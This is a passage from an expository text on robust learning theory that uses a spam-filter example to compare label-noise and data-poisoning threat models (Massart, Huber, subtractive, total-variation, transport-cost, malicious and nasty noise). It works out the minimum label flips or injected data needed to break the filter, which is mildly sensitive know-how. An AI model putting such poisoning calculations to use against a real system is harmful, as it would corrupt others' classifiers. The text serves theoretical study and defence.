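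Knowing that the best classifier survives the noise also does not provide a way to find it. For linear classifiers under Massart noise, Diochnos describes an efficient algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues that produces a classifier with an observed error of at most b plus a small tolerance. This bound can be far above the lowest achievable error. If a perfect linear classifier exists and the flip rate averages 0.05 but reaches 0.4 on a few messages, the perfect classifier has an observed error of 0.05, while the algorithm guarantees only an error of at most about 0.4.

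If the flip rate can depend on both the message and its label, the majority label can change for some messages and not for others. Menon and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for noise that is highest on the most ambiguous messages. Under some further conditions, this noise preserves the order of messages by spam probability, so a learner can still rank mail correctly even if it sets the spam threshold in the wrong place.

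### Undoing a known corruption

A learner that knows the flip rates can correct for them. In *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) call a corruption T reconstructible if some R satisfies RT = I, so that applying R to the corrupted distribution recovers the clean one. R usually has negative entries, which a Markov kernel cannot have. R acts on the distribution, so it can't be used to identify which individual labels were flipped.

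With two classes, label noise is reconstructible unless the flip rates sum to 1 (ρ_spam + ρ_legit = 1). They do when every label is flipped with probability 0.5, and also when all spam is relabelled as legitimate. Missing labels are reconstructible as long as some labels remain. Partial labels, where the annotator lists several candidates that always include the true one, are also reconstructible unless every list names every class.

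In practice the learner can leave the distribution alone and change the loss. For a prediction a, it needs a corrected loss c whose average over the possible flips equals the clean loss ℓ. With symmetric flips at rate σ, and −y for the label opposite to y, this gives two equations:

(1 − σ) c(y, a) + σ c(−y, a) = ℓ(y, a)

σ c(y, a) + (1 − σ) c(−y, a) = ℓ(−y, a)

Multiply the first by 1 − σ and the second by σ, then subtract. The terms in c(−y, a) cancel, and (1 − σ)² − σ² = 1 − 2σ, so

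c(y, a) = [(1 − σ) ℓ(y, a) − σ ℓ(−y, a)] / (1 − 2σ).

For the 0-1 loss at σ = 0.2, the corrected loss is 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 when a prediction disagrees with the noisy label and −0.2/0.6 = −1/3 when it agrees. The filter's rule disagrees with 26% of the noisy labels, so its average corrected loss is 0.26 × 4/3 − 0.74 × 1/3 = 0.10, which equals its clean error.

For the 0-1 loss, the correction only shifts and rescales the observed error, so it can't change which classifier has the lowest error. Under symmetric flips it doesn't need to, and it is used to estimate the clean error. With convex losses, the correction can change which classifier has the lowest loss, because it restores the average loss that the learner would have minimised on clean data. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove that a large family of convex losses can stay convex after correction, so the optimisation remains tractable.

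Learning with the corrected loss requires a larger sample. In the example, the corrected loss runs from −1/3 to 4/3, a range 5/3 times as wide as that of the 0-1 loss, so the standard bound needs (5/3)² ≈ 2.8 times as many messages for the same precision. Angluin and Laird's factor is the same. Van Rooyen and Williamson's upper bounds suggest a factor of only 1.78, because they depend on the largest absolute value of the loss, which is 4/3 for the corrected loss and 1 for the 0-1 loss. That overstates how many clean messages are needed, since the 0-1 loss is never negative, so 2.8 is the safer figure. At 2.8, a noisy label is worth buying only if it costs less than about 36% as much as a clean one.

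They also use the kernel's worst-case shrinkage factor, 0.6 here, to prove a lower bound on error for every learning method. Where their technique gives the usual 1/√n bound for clean data, learning from the noisy labels takes at least 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as much data to reach the same bound. The error still falls as 1/√n, so reconstructible corruption slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

### Where the flip rates come from

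The correction depends on accurate noise rates. If the filter's owner assumes σ = 0.1 when the true rate is 0.2, the estimated clean error is (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.20, compared with a true value of 0.10. If the owner assumes 0.3, the estimate is (0.26 − 0.3)/0.4 = −0.10, which is impossible. Overestimating the rate produces twice the error that underestimating it does, which is consistent with van Rooyen and Williamson's advice to err on the low side.

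Noisy data alone often can't determine the flip rate. The observed spam shares of 74% and 26% fit any symmetric flip rate from 0 to 0.26, each with its own clean distribution. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that, in general, noise rates are not identifiable without further structural assumptions, even when flips depend on the class alone. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) estimates the rates from noisy samples under one such assumption, that each label appears more often on examples of its own class than on those of any other class.

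Instance-dependent noise is harder because every input has its own matrix of flip rates. Recent work assumes structure in how those matrices vary. *MIND* (2026) treats the noise as a mixture of a few error modes and assumes that each mode occupies its own region of the feature space. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires only that the two flip rates sum to less than 1 at every input. Its theory covers both class-dependent and instance-dependent noise, with different convergence rates.

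Without such assumptions, sophisticated methods may help little in the worst case. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that the worst-case error of any method has a lower bound proportional to the noise level. According to *Label Noise* (2024), a learner that minimises observed errors as if there were no noise is nearly optimal under instance-dependent noise. This result concerns the hardest problems that the noise permits, so a method that exploits some regularity in a particular dataset can still do better.

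Experiments also suggest that the noise rate alone is a poor guide to difficulty. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded images and table records and had a pool of classifiers label the results. A photograph of a dog, for example, starts to look like a black cat as it loses contrast. They built 90 benchmark settings from two image collections and one table of personal records. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, failed in some of these settings but not at comparable noise levels when the errors came from unreliable raters. An attacker could presumably do more damage, since nobody designed this noise to defeat those two methods.

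### Flips that an attacker chooses

Suppose an attacker wants "link" to predict "legitimate" and can change only labels. It has to push linked messages just past a tie.

| Flips | Rate at the tie | Share of all labels altered |
|---|---|---|
| Every label | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| All spam labels | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| Spam labels on linked messages | 0.444 | 0.20 |

Symmetric flips can't achieve this because they reach a tie only at a rate of 0.5, which the noise model excludes. An attacker who flips only spam labels avoids relabeling linked legitimate mail as spam, which would strengthen the association the attacker wants to break. The tie then comes when 0.9(1 − ρ) = 0.5, or ρ = 4/9 ≈ 0.444. Since half of all mail is spam, this changes 22.2% of the labels. If the attacker leaves unlinked spam alone, the required rate among linked spam is still 4/9, but the share of all labels changed falls to 0.45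 × 4/9 = 0.20. Just past the tie, the clean error is 0.50, the same as after the 21 flips among 100 messages.

The required flip rate falls from 0.5 to 0.444 only because some linked messages are legitimate to begin with. If a message is spam with probability s > ½, flipping only spam labels produces a tie between spam and legitimate labels at a flip rate of 1 − 1/(2s). For s = 1 this rate is 0.5, the same as for symmetric flips. For s = 0.6 it is 0.167, so ambiguous messages can be overturned at a much lower flip rate.

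A theorem about malicious classification noise depends on the same condition. In this model, each message is selected independently with probability η < ½, and an adversary chooses the labels of the selected messages. Sloan proved that if a perfect classifier exists, the sample size that suffices against random flips also suffices here. The proof, as Diochnos presents it, starts from a sample in which every selected label is flipped. Each label the adversary leaves correct reduces the perfect classifier's disagreements with the sample by one, and any other classifier's by at most one, so choosing which labels to flip gives the adversary no advantage. But in the spam example no rule is perfect, and an adversary with η = 0.45 can succeed by flipping only the labels of selected spam messages that contain links.

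Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by who selects the examples. Under noise, a random process selects them, even if an adversary then decides what to do with them, whereas a poisoner selects them itself, within a budget. Agnostic or adversarial label noise also lets the attacker choose the examples when it limits only the average share ν of flipped labels. Menon and colleagues note that, for data that a classifier could separate perfectly, learning under such a limit is effectively agnostic learning, in which the learner assumes nothing about how labels arise and tries to match the best classifier available to it.

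A guarantee remains, but a weaker one. Changing a share ν of the labels changes any classifier's error by at most ν. Let f* be the best classifier on clean data and f̂ the best on corrupted data. Then

R(f̂) ≤ R̃(f̂) + ν ≤ R̃(f*) + ν ≤ R(f*) + 2ν.

At ν = 0.20, the bound on the filter's error is 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.50. The attack on linked spam causes exactly this error, so the factor of 2 can't be improved in general, even with more data.

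Diochnos gives an example in which an attacker can force errors even though one of the rules available to the learner is perfect. The inputs are strings of bits, and the correct label depends only on how many ones a string contains. The learner chooses a label for each count separately. The attacker picks counts that together cover slightly more than a fraction ε of the inputs and flips a bare majority of the training labels for each count. With long strings and a large enough sample, flipping slightly more than a fraction ε/2 of all training labels forces an error of at least ε.

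### Correction against an attacker who responds

Loss correction requires one fixed, known kernel, and van Rooyen and Williamson claim only that it works under that condition. They warn that a learner that assumes the wrong corruption may rank classifiers wrongly. Suppose the owner corrects for symmetric flips at 0.2 while the attacker relabels slightly more than 4/9 of linked spam. The classifier that labels everything legitimate now has an observed error of about 0.30 and is selected. Its corrected error is (0.30 − 0.2)/0.6 ≈ 0.17, but its true error is 0.50. The correction doesn't change which classifier is selected, and it moves the error estimate further from the true value.

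An owner who discovers that someone is flipping 4/9 of all spam labels can do better. For unequal rates, van Rooyen and Williamson's corrected loss is

c(y, a) = [(1 − ρ₋ᵧ) ℓ(y, a) − ρᵧ ℓ(−y, a)] / (1 − ρ_spam − ρ_legit),

where ρᵧ is the rate at which the true label y flips. With ρ_spam = 4/9 and ρ_legit = 0, messages labelled legitimate keep their ordinary loss. For a message labelled spam, the answer "legitimate" costs 1.8 and the answer "spam" costs −0.8. Linked messages now contribute 0.05 to the average loss if the filter calls them spam and 0.45 if it calls them legitimate, just as on clean data, and the attack fails.

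But this correction lowers the cut-off for calling a group of messages spam from 50% spam labels to 27.8%. An attacker who knows this can leave the spam labels alone and relabel legitimate messages without links as spam. Only 10% of unlinked mail is spam, and raising the share of spam labels there past 27.8% takes flips on about 8.9% of all mail. The filter then calls everything spam, again with a clean error of 0.50. The smallest such attack on the uncorrected filter needed flips on 20% of all mail, so the owner's defence against the first attack more than halves the number of labels an attacker must flip.

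Re-estimating the rates after each attack doesn't restore the guarantee, because the attacker can choose flips that violate whatever assumption makes the rates identifiable. Clean data that the attacker can't reach would help more. Van Rooyen and Williamson describe a procedure, going back to Kearns, that trains one classifier for each of a range of possible corruptions and keeps the one that best predicts a small trusted sample. The attacker can still spoil the training data but can't influence the choice among the candidates.

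## Adversaries limited to distributions near the clean one

An oblivious adversary must choose a corrupted distribution P̃ from a permitted set before the training sample is drawn. The classical sets contain every P̃ that an adversary can produce by adding, removing or replacing up to a share ε of the data.

### Adding, removing and replacing

In Huber contamination, also called additive contamination, the adversary chooses a distribution Q and the training data come from the mixture

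P̃ = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

Each training message comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from Q. A distribution P̃ has this form exactly when P̃(z) ≥ (1 − ε)P(z) for every kind of message z, because the remainder, P̃ − (1 − ε)P, can serve as εQ.

In subtractive contamination, the adversary discards a fraction ε of the clean probability mass and rescales the rest, so P̃ is P conditional on an event of probability 1 − ε. Whether an example is discarded may depend partly on chance, as in the earlier example of an attacker who deletes half of all linked spam. P̃ now has an upper bound, P̃(z) ≤ P(z)/(1 − ε).

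The adversary in total variation contamination removes a share ε of P's probability mass and puts the same amount back anywhere. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* calls this general contamination and notes that it yields exactly the distributions within total variation distance ε of P.

These conditions give the smallest budget with which each adversary could produce a known P̃. The careless annotator's distribution, with cells 0.37, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.37, lies at a total variation distance of 0.16 from P. No cell fell below 0.37/0.45 = 82.2% of its clean value, so a Huber adversary could produce the same distribution with ε = 0.178. A subtractive adversary would need ε = 1 − 0.05/0.13 = 0.615, because it can raise the share of linked legitimate mail from 5% to 13% only by removing other mail.

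The total variation set with budget ε contains the Huber and subtraction sets with the same budget. For a Huber mixture, the distance between P̃ and P is ε times the distance between Q and P, so it is at most ε. For subtraction, let E be the distribution of the discarded mail. Then P = (1 − ε)P̃ + εE, which is a Huber mixture with P and P̃ exchanged. The same bound holds because total variation distance is symmetric.

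No other inclusion holds in general, even if one of the budgets is multiplied by a constant. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) proves this with distributions on two points. Suppose invoices make up 1% of a company's mail. A subtractive adversary with a 1% budget can remove every invoice. A Huber adversary with the same budget can't reduce them below 0.99% of the mail, and it can eliminate them only at ε = 1, when no clean data remain. But a Huber adversary can introduce a kind of message that never occurs under P, which a subtractive adversary can't do at any budget.

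The names of these models vary between sources. Some lecture notes use "Huber contamination" for strong contamination, in which the adversary inspects the finished sample and replaces part of it. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, list five models, from Huber's mixture to a fully adversarial one. Their "Huber's deterministic contamination" allows at most nε outliers, whereas the number of outliers in the mixture is random. This difference matters little, because an estimator's worst-case risk under the mixture is at most its risk under the deterministic model with budget 2ε, plus a term that shrinks like e^(−nε/3). They also use "oblivious" more broadly than this section does, for outliers that may depend on one another but not on the clean points.

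### What one attack costs under each model

An attacker wants "link" to stop predicting "spam". Spam with a link has probability 0.45 and legitimate mail with a link has probability 0.05, so the attacker has to close a gap of 0.40.

**Total variation.** The attacker moves mass m directly from linked spam to linked legitimate mail. One cell loses m and the other gains m, so the gap shrinks by 2m:

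0.45 − m = 0.05 + m, so m = 0.20.

**Huber.** Nothing can be removed, so the attacker puts all of Q on linked legitimate mail. The clean part of the mixture still contains the gap, scaled down by 1 − ε:

(1 − ε)0.45 = (1 − ε)0.05 + ε, so ε = 0.40/1.40 = 2/7 ≈ 0.286.

**Subtractive.** Nothing can be added, so the attacker discards linked spam until only 0.05 is left:

0.45 − ε = 0.05, so ε = 0.40.

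Rescaling multiplies both linked cells by 1/0.60, so they stay tied. With a budget just above any of these, the filter classifies every message as legitimate, and its clean error is 0.50. Apart from the one extra edit that breaks each tie, these budgets match the earlier counts for 100 messages.

Closing a gap g requires a corruption level of g/2 by replacement (total variation), g/(1 + g) by addition (Huber) and g by subtraction. Subtraction therefore always requires twice as much corruption as replacement. Addition requires almost as much as subtraction when the gap is small, and much less when it is large. Reversing the filter's entire rule, which produces a clean error of 0.90, means closing a gap of 0.40 in each group, or 0.80 in total. This requires a corruption level of 0.40 for total variation, 0.80/1.80 ≈ 0.444 for Huber and 0.80 for subtraction.

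*Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives the same formulas for the budgets at which two distributions a distance g apart become indistinguishable. Here the two distributions are P and P with the labels on linked mail swapped, and g is 0.40.

How much weaker an adversary is when it can only delete points, rather than add them, depends on the task. According to the textbook, a single added point can move the sample mean by any amount, while deleting a point matters only if the clean sample already contained an extreme one. In a filter that counts labels, each added message changes a count by only one, so adding messages doesn't give the attacker the same leverage.

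### How many samples each model costs a tester

Vallinayagam and colleagues compare the three models on a simpler task than training a filter. A tester knows two distributions and must decide which one produced the data. An adversary may replace the true distribution with any other in the permitted set around it. The sample complexity is the smallest number of draws at which some test keeps the sum of its two worst-case error probabilities to at most 1/10.

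Their main example has three outcomes. Suppose a company receives mail from one of two suppliers:

| | Plain | Link | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 0.490 | 0.508 | 0.002 |
| Supplier B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The usual test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all messages. On clean data, an attachment has an infinite ratio, so one attachment proves that the mail comes from A. Peter Huber showed in 1965 that the best test against additive or total variation contamination clips the ratios at an upper and a lower limit. The limits come from the least favourable pair, the two corrupted distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that such a pair also exists for subtractive contamination and give a formula for it.

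Up to a constant factor, the sample complexity is 1/H², where H² is the sum over all outcomes of (√P_A(z) − √P_B(z))² for the least favourable pair. Their formulas give these values for the two suppliers:

| Contamination | ε | 1/H² | Upper limit on the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 480 | None |
| Subtractive | 0.001 | 930 | None |
| Huber | 0.001 | 4,100 | 2.0 |
| Total variation | 0.001 | 15,600 | 1.016 |

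The subtractive adversary can delete half of A's attachments, but any attachment that survives still proves that the message came from A. The Huber adversary can add attachments to B's mail until they make up 0.1% of it, so an attachment favours A by only two to one. The total variation adversary can do both, which makes attachments about equally common in the two streams and nearly worthless as evidence. With a budget of about 0.002, the subtractive and Huber adversaries can also remove the evidence that attachments provide, and 1/H² is roughly 15,000 for each.

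Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that doubling the budget is enough in general. Write n_Hub(ε), n_Sub(ε) and n_TV(ε) for the sample complexities. Up to constant factors that don't depend on the two distributions,

n_Hub(ε) ≤ n_TV(ε) ≤ n_Hub(2ε),

n_Sub(ε) ≤ n_TV(ε) ≤ n_Sub((2 + δ)ε),

n_Sub(ε) ≤ n_Hub(ε) ≤ n_Sub((1 + δ)ε),

where δ can be any fixed positive number. The bounds hold while ε is at most a quarter of the distance between the two distributions, and those with a δ also need ε to be small. The result is surprising because the permitted sets don't contain one another even after rescaling, so the proof can't let one adversary imitate another. It compares the clipping limits instead.

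Vallinayagam and colleagues define subtractive contamination by P̃ ≤ (1 + ε)P, so the removed share is ε/(1 + ε). This share is almost equal to ε for the small budgets in their theorems, but the difference matters for larger ones. For example, the spam-filter attack that discards 40% of the mail has ε = 2/3.

The factor of 2 can matter because the sample complexity can change sharply with ε. Vallinayagam and colleagues let the suppliers' differences shrink in proportion to ε, with attachments at 2ε. Under total variation contamination, the sample complexity is then of order 1/ε², but lowering the budget from ε to ε − ε^(1+t), for any t between 0 and ½, reduces it to order 1/ε^(1+2t). As ε shrinks, this change in the budget becomes negligible relative to ε, but the number of samples falls by a growing factor. The effect is still mild at ε = 0.001, where cutting the budget by a fifth lowers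 1/H² from 15,600 to about 9,300.

For the same family of distributions, Vallinayagam and colleagues show that if a test is calibrated to a slightly too small ε, its error probability can tend to 1 as the sample grows. Overestimating the budget is safer but can require far more samples than the true budget would. When ε is at most one ninth of H² for the clean distributions, which is about 0.00023 for the two suppliers, corruption increases the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor.

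Some plausible models don't fit the pattern. In one, the adversary must keep the probability of every outcome between 1 − Cε and 1 + Cε times its clean value. For any fixed C, the adversary can't cancel the attachments once ε is small, because it can remove only a small fraction of A's and can't give any to B. The sample complexity stays at order 1/ε, and no constant rescaling raises it to the 1/ε² of total variation contamination.

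These bounds apply to a choice between two known distributions. They don't automatically apply to a learner who has to find a classifier, because that learner faces many candidates at once. However, the spam filter's figures also stay within a factor of 2.

### A price for every change

The three models treat all messages alike. A real attacker may find some changes easy and others impossible, and Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, give a definition that can express this. A cost function ρ(z, z̃) states the price of turning a clean point z into z̃. Prices are never negative, leaving a point alone is free, and an infinite price marks a forbidden change. The adversary may choose P̃ if some coupling of P and P̃ satisfies

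E[ρ(z, z̃)] ≤ 1.

The budget is always 1, so a stronger adversary is one that faces lower prices.

Setting ρ = 1/ε for every change recovers total variation contamination. The average of ρ is then the probability that z and z̃ differ, divided by ε. Its minimum over all couplings is the total variation distance divided by ε, so the adversary may choose P̃ exactly when that distance is at most ε.

For label-only corruption, the distance between two examples is 1/ν if they differ only in their labels, and infinite if their inputs differ. This is the agnostic label noise of the previous section, where the attacker flips at most a share ν of all labels. The attack on "link" moves the distribution a distance of 0.20/ν, so it needs ν = 0.20, the same budget as under total variation. Restricting this attacker to labels doesn't make the filter harder to attack, because the attack that needed the smallest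 budget already changed only labels.

Forbidding label changes and assigning a transport cost of 1/ε to input changes raises the ε needed for the attack to 0.40, because removing links from spam reduces the mass of linked spam without adding to the mass of linked non-spam.

A coupling matches clean points with corrupted points, so it cannot by itself represent messages being added or removed. To handle additive and subtractive contamination, Blanc and Valiant add an empty symbol to the data. A subtractive adversary can turn a message into the empty symbol at a cost of 1/ε and can make no other change. For additive contamination, a share ε of the clean distribution starts as empty symbols, which the adversary can replace with messages at zero cost, but it cannot change real messages. In the Huber attack on the filter, 2/7 of the stream starts as empty symbols, and the attacker replaces all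 of them with linked legitimate mail.

Since every coupling determines a Markov kernel κ, the condition can also be written as a limit on kernels. For finitely many kinds of message it reads

Σ over z of P(z) Σ over z̃ of κ(z, z̃) ρ(z, z̃) ≤ 1.

A threat model of this type is therefore a set of kernels whose average penalty stays within a budget. Infinite penalties force some matrix entries to zero, and finite penalties limit the remaining changes on average. For example, the total variation attack with the smallest penalty relabels 4/9 of linked spam, for an average penalty of 0.45 × 4/9 × 1/ε = 0.20/ε.

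The limit applies to the average over P, so the same kernel can satisfy it for one clean distribution and exceed it for another. For example, relabelling 4/9 of linked spam uses more of the limit where linked spam is more common. Because the limit applies to an average, no cost function can express a separate cap on each message, like the one that protected the filter's rule earlier.

Blanc and Valiant attach the same prices to an adversary that sees the sample first, and their main theorem compares the two.

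### Small changes to many points

Total variation contamination allows any change to a few points and no change to the rest. An attacker who adds one unusual word to every training message has moved the distribution by the maximum distance of 1, although each message looks nearly the same as before. A transport budget measures this kind of attack better. The Wasserstein-1 distance between P and P̃ is the smallest average distance between a clean point and its corrupted version, over all couplings:

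W₁(P, P̃) = min E‖z − z̃‖.

A budget of W₁ ≤ r corresponds to the cost function ρ(z, z̃) = ‖z − z̃‖/r. If distance counts added words and r = 1, the attacker can add one word to every message, or a hundred words to one message in a hundred. The Wasserstein-2 distance averages squared distances and takes the square root, so it penalizes concentrated changes more. With the same budget, an attacker who alters one message in a hundred can add only ten words to each altered message, because √(0.01 × 10²) = 1.

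What such a budget permits depends heavily on the distance. An image from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. Let each number run from 0 to 1 and compare a faint change to the whole image with a small, conspicuous patch:

| Change | Largest single change | Euclidean distance | Sum of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 92 |
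| A 3 × 3 patch turns from black to white | 1 | 5.20 | 27 |

The faint change is about a third as large as the patch when measured by Euclidean distance, but more than three times as large when measured by the sum of changes. A limit that rules out one of these edits can allow the other, so a guarantee against "small" changes is meaningful only if it specifies the distance measure.

Labels raise the same difficulty, because the distance has to put them on one scale with inputs. Suppose adding or removing a link counts as a distance of 1 and changing a label as c. To stop "link" from predicting "spam", the attacker can flip labels on 20% of the mail, for a transport cost of 0.20c, or strip links from 40% of it, for a transport cost of 0.40. Flipping labels has the lower transport cost only if c < 2. The value of c has to reflect how hard the attacker finds each kind of change, which the data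 don't determine.

Transport budgets with a suitable distance describe faint alterations to a whole image collection well, but they are less well suited to attacks that faintly alter only a few images. A total variation budget of 0.01 covers Xu and colleagues' imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images, but it would also let the attacker replace those images and their labels entirely. A transport budget limits the total amount of alteration, but it would let the attacker concentrate all of it in a handful of grossly altered images.

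A cost function can combine the limits by assigning 1/ε to a change that keeps the label and moves the image by at most r, and infinity to any other change. The resulting set of distributions is much smaller than either of the broader ones. It still describes only an attacker who commits to a distribution in advance, which Xu and colleagues' attacker does not do.

### Many small shifts and a few outliers

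Data can suffer from both problems at once, with many points slightly off and a few entirely wrong. A distributional version of this model first lets the adversary move P to some P′ with W₁(P, P′) ≤ r, and then from P′ to any P̃ within total variation distance ε. The cost function

ρ(z, z̃) = the smaller of ‖z − z̃‖/r and 1/ε

describes nearly the same set. The price of a point rises with the size of the change until it reaches 1/ε, after which the adversary can do anything it likes with that point at no extra charge. If the average price is at most 1, then at most a share ε of points can have reached the ceiling, and the others have moved by at most r on average. Conversely, an adversary with budgets r/2 and ε/2 spends at most ½ on shifts and ½ on outliers. The two descriptions thus differ by at most a factor of 2 in the budgets.

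Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, study how well one can estimate the mean of d-dimensional data corrupted in this way. Their adversary edits a finite sample, so averages over the n points take the place of expectations. They consider two limits on the shifts:

- The weak version limits the average Euclidean length of the shifts to r.
- The strong version requires only that, along every single direction, the average size of the shift is at most r.

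The strong adversary with radius r can do everything the weak one can at the same radius, and the weak adversary needs a radius of up to r√d to match it. For example, if the strong adversary adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation r to every coordinate, each point moves by about r√d in total, but by only about 0.8r on average along any one direction. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55, so a bound proved for the weak model becomes up to 55 times looser in r when applied to the strong one. The strong version also falls outside the cost-function definition, because it sets a separate budget for every direction.

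Each corruption is manageable alone. Shifts under either limit move the sample average by at most r, so the plain average is good enough. Against outliers, efficient algorithms look for points that inflate the variance in some direction and reduce their influence. These algorithms assume that the clean points have a bounded covariance, but shifts that are small on average can violate this assumption. Pittas and Pensia give an example in which two points move by rn/2 each, in opposite directions. The average shift is r, but the variance along that line grows in proportion to r²n, without limit as the sample grows.

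Their main theorem says that the existing algorithms work anyway. A few badly shifted points cause almost all of the damage, and the algorithm can count those as outliers. The hard step is to show that one large subset of the points behaves well in every direction at once, because under the strong limit the worst points may differ from one direction to the next. For data with identity covariance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the error is then, up to a constant factor and a small term for the chance of failure,

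ε√log(1/ε) + r + √(d/n).

The effects of the two corruptions on the error add up. If the clean data are known only to have variance at most 1 in every direction, √ε replaces the first term and the last term gains a logarithmic factor. At ε = 0.01, the first term rises from about 0.02 to 0.10. In an earlier paper, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee handled only the weak shifts and suspected that no efficient algorithm could reach the better rate. The theorem disproves this, and r enters the error in the same way under the strong and weak limits.

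Even when the mean can be estimated accurately, an attacker with a small transport budget can ruin a classifier. Suppose images of cats and dogs are equally common and have the same distribution along some direction, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An attacker shifts every cat by 0.05 along this direction and every dog by 0.05 the opposite way. The transport cost is 0.05, and the overall mean does not change, but the two class means are now ten standard deviations apart. A classifier trained on the corrupted images that uses only this direction makes almost no errors on them, but is right only half the time on clean images. The attack works because a budget that is small compared with the overall spread of the data can be large compared with the spread along the feature the classifier uses.

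## Adversaries that see the sample before corrupting it

An adaptive adversary sees the clean sample S before deciding what to corrupt. Xu and colleagues' attacker is adaptive, as is anyone who edits a finished dataset. In this section, η is the share of the data that the adversary may corrupt, and ε is a tolerance for error.

### A kernel on whole datasets

Because an adaptive adversary's edits can depend on the whole sample, its kernel has to act on whole datasets. Such a kernel assigns to each clean sample S a probability distribution K(S, ·) over corrupted samples S̃, and the probability that the learner's training set falls in a set A of possible datasets is

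Pr(S̃ ∈ A) = ∫ K(S, A) Pⁿ(dS).

*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) defines an adversary as a randomised function K from samples to samples. The two samples may differ in size, so the function can add and delete examples directly. Corrupting each example separately is the special case in which K is a product of n copies of one kernel κ.

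In general, S̃ is not a set of independent draws from any P̃. Blanc and Valiant show this with a fair coin, and the same argument applies to the labels in the spam example, because half of all mail is spam. Suppose the adversary may change up to half of the labels. It counts the labels in the sample and gives every message the more common one, tossing a coin if there is a tie. With probability 0.5 every label is then "spam", and otherwise every label is "legitimate". Each label is still "spam" with probability 0.5, as under P, but the labels are no longer independent. Even for a sample of two, the joint distribution of the labels is at a total variation distance of at least 0.41 from that of any two independent draws from one distribution.

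The budget changes form as well. For an oblivious adversary, the price of the corruption has to stay within the limit on average over P. An adaptive adversary has to respect the limit on every sample it sees:

(1/n) Σ ρ(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ) ≤ 1,

where zᵢ is the i-th clean example, z̃ᵢ is its corrupted version, and ρ is the price of the change. With ρ = 1/η for every change, the adversary may alter at most ηn examples.

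### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Learning theorists studied two adversaries of this general kind long before the term "data poisoning" became common. Leslie Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li analysed it in 1993. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise in 2002. The definitions below follow *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

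Malicious noise at rate η produces the training set one example at a time:

1. Draw an example from P.
2. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability η.
3. On tails, the learner receives the example unchanged. On heads, the adversary replaces it with any input and any label. The adversary knows all earlier examples but no later ones.

Nasty noise at rate η starts from the complete sample:

1. Draw n examples from P.
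2. The adversary reads all of them and chooses which ones to corrupt. The number it chooses must follow a binomial distribution with mean ηn, but it may save its larger numbers for samples in which they do more harm.
3. The adversary replaces the chosen examples with any inputs and labels.

A common variant, which statisticians call strong contamination, fixes the number of replacements at ηn.

The two adversaries differ in both what they know and what they control. A variant called strong malicious noise separates these differences by letting the adversary see the whole sample and all the coin tosses before it acts, while the coins still select which examples it corrupts. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) instead studies an adversary that must choose all its points before the sample is drawn, but may coordinate them with one another.

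| Model | Who selects the examples to corrupt | What the adversary has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Chance | Nothing, and it draws its points independently |
| Coordinated outliers | Chance | Nothing |
| Malicious noise | Chance | All earlier examples |
| Strong malicious noise | Chance | The whole sample |
| Nasty noise | The adversary | The whole sample |

All five adversaries know P and the learning algorithm.

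If the examples to corrupt are selected at random, the adversary in effect only adds data, because it can't choose to remove the clean examples that hurt its attack most. A malicious adversary therefore needs the Huber budget of 0.286 for the attack on "link", while a nasty adversary needs only the total variation budget of 0.20.

The dependence between examples also undermines ordinary validation. On clean data, a learner can get more reliable results by training on several separate parts of the data and keeping the classifier that does best on a held-out part. A nasty adversary sees all the parts together and can coordinate its changes to the held-out part with its changes to the others. Blanc and colleagues prove that the usual procedure can fail for this reason. They also give a more elaborate procedure that works but needs a larger sample.

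### Running the learner on a random subsample

Seeing the sample gives an adversary only a limited advantage. Blanc and Valiant start with any learner A that uses n examples and performs well against the oblivious adversary for some cost function ρ. They then build a learner A′ that takes m examples, picks n of them at random without replacement, and runs A on those.

If m is large enough, A′ does as well against the adaptive adversary as A does against the oblivious one. More exactly, take any yes-or-no question about the learner's output, such as "Is the clean error above 0.15?" The highest probability of a "yes" that the adaptive adversary can force on A′ differs by at most ε from the highest that the oblivious adversary can force on A. A sample of size

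m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴)

is enough. Here d is the largest number of values that one data point can have after corruption, counting its clean value. If the adversary can only flip labels between two classes, or only delete messages, d = 2. If it can replace a message with anything, d is the number of possible messages.

Subsampling helps because the adversary has to finish making its changes to the full set of m examples before anyone knows which n of them A will use, so it can't tailor those changes to the n examples. On average, the share of corrupted examples is the same in the subsample as in the full set.

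The attack that makes all labels agree survives subsampling, since the labels in any subsample still agree. No single oblivious attack reproduces this, but an oblivious adversary could toss a coin before the draw to decide whether to relabel all mail as spam or all mail as legitimate. Each choice moves the distribution by 0.5, which is within the budget, and the labels then have exactly the same distribution as under the adaptive attack.

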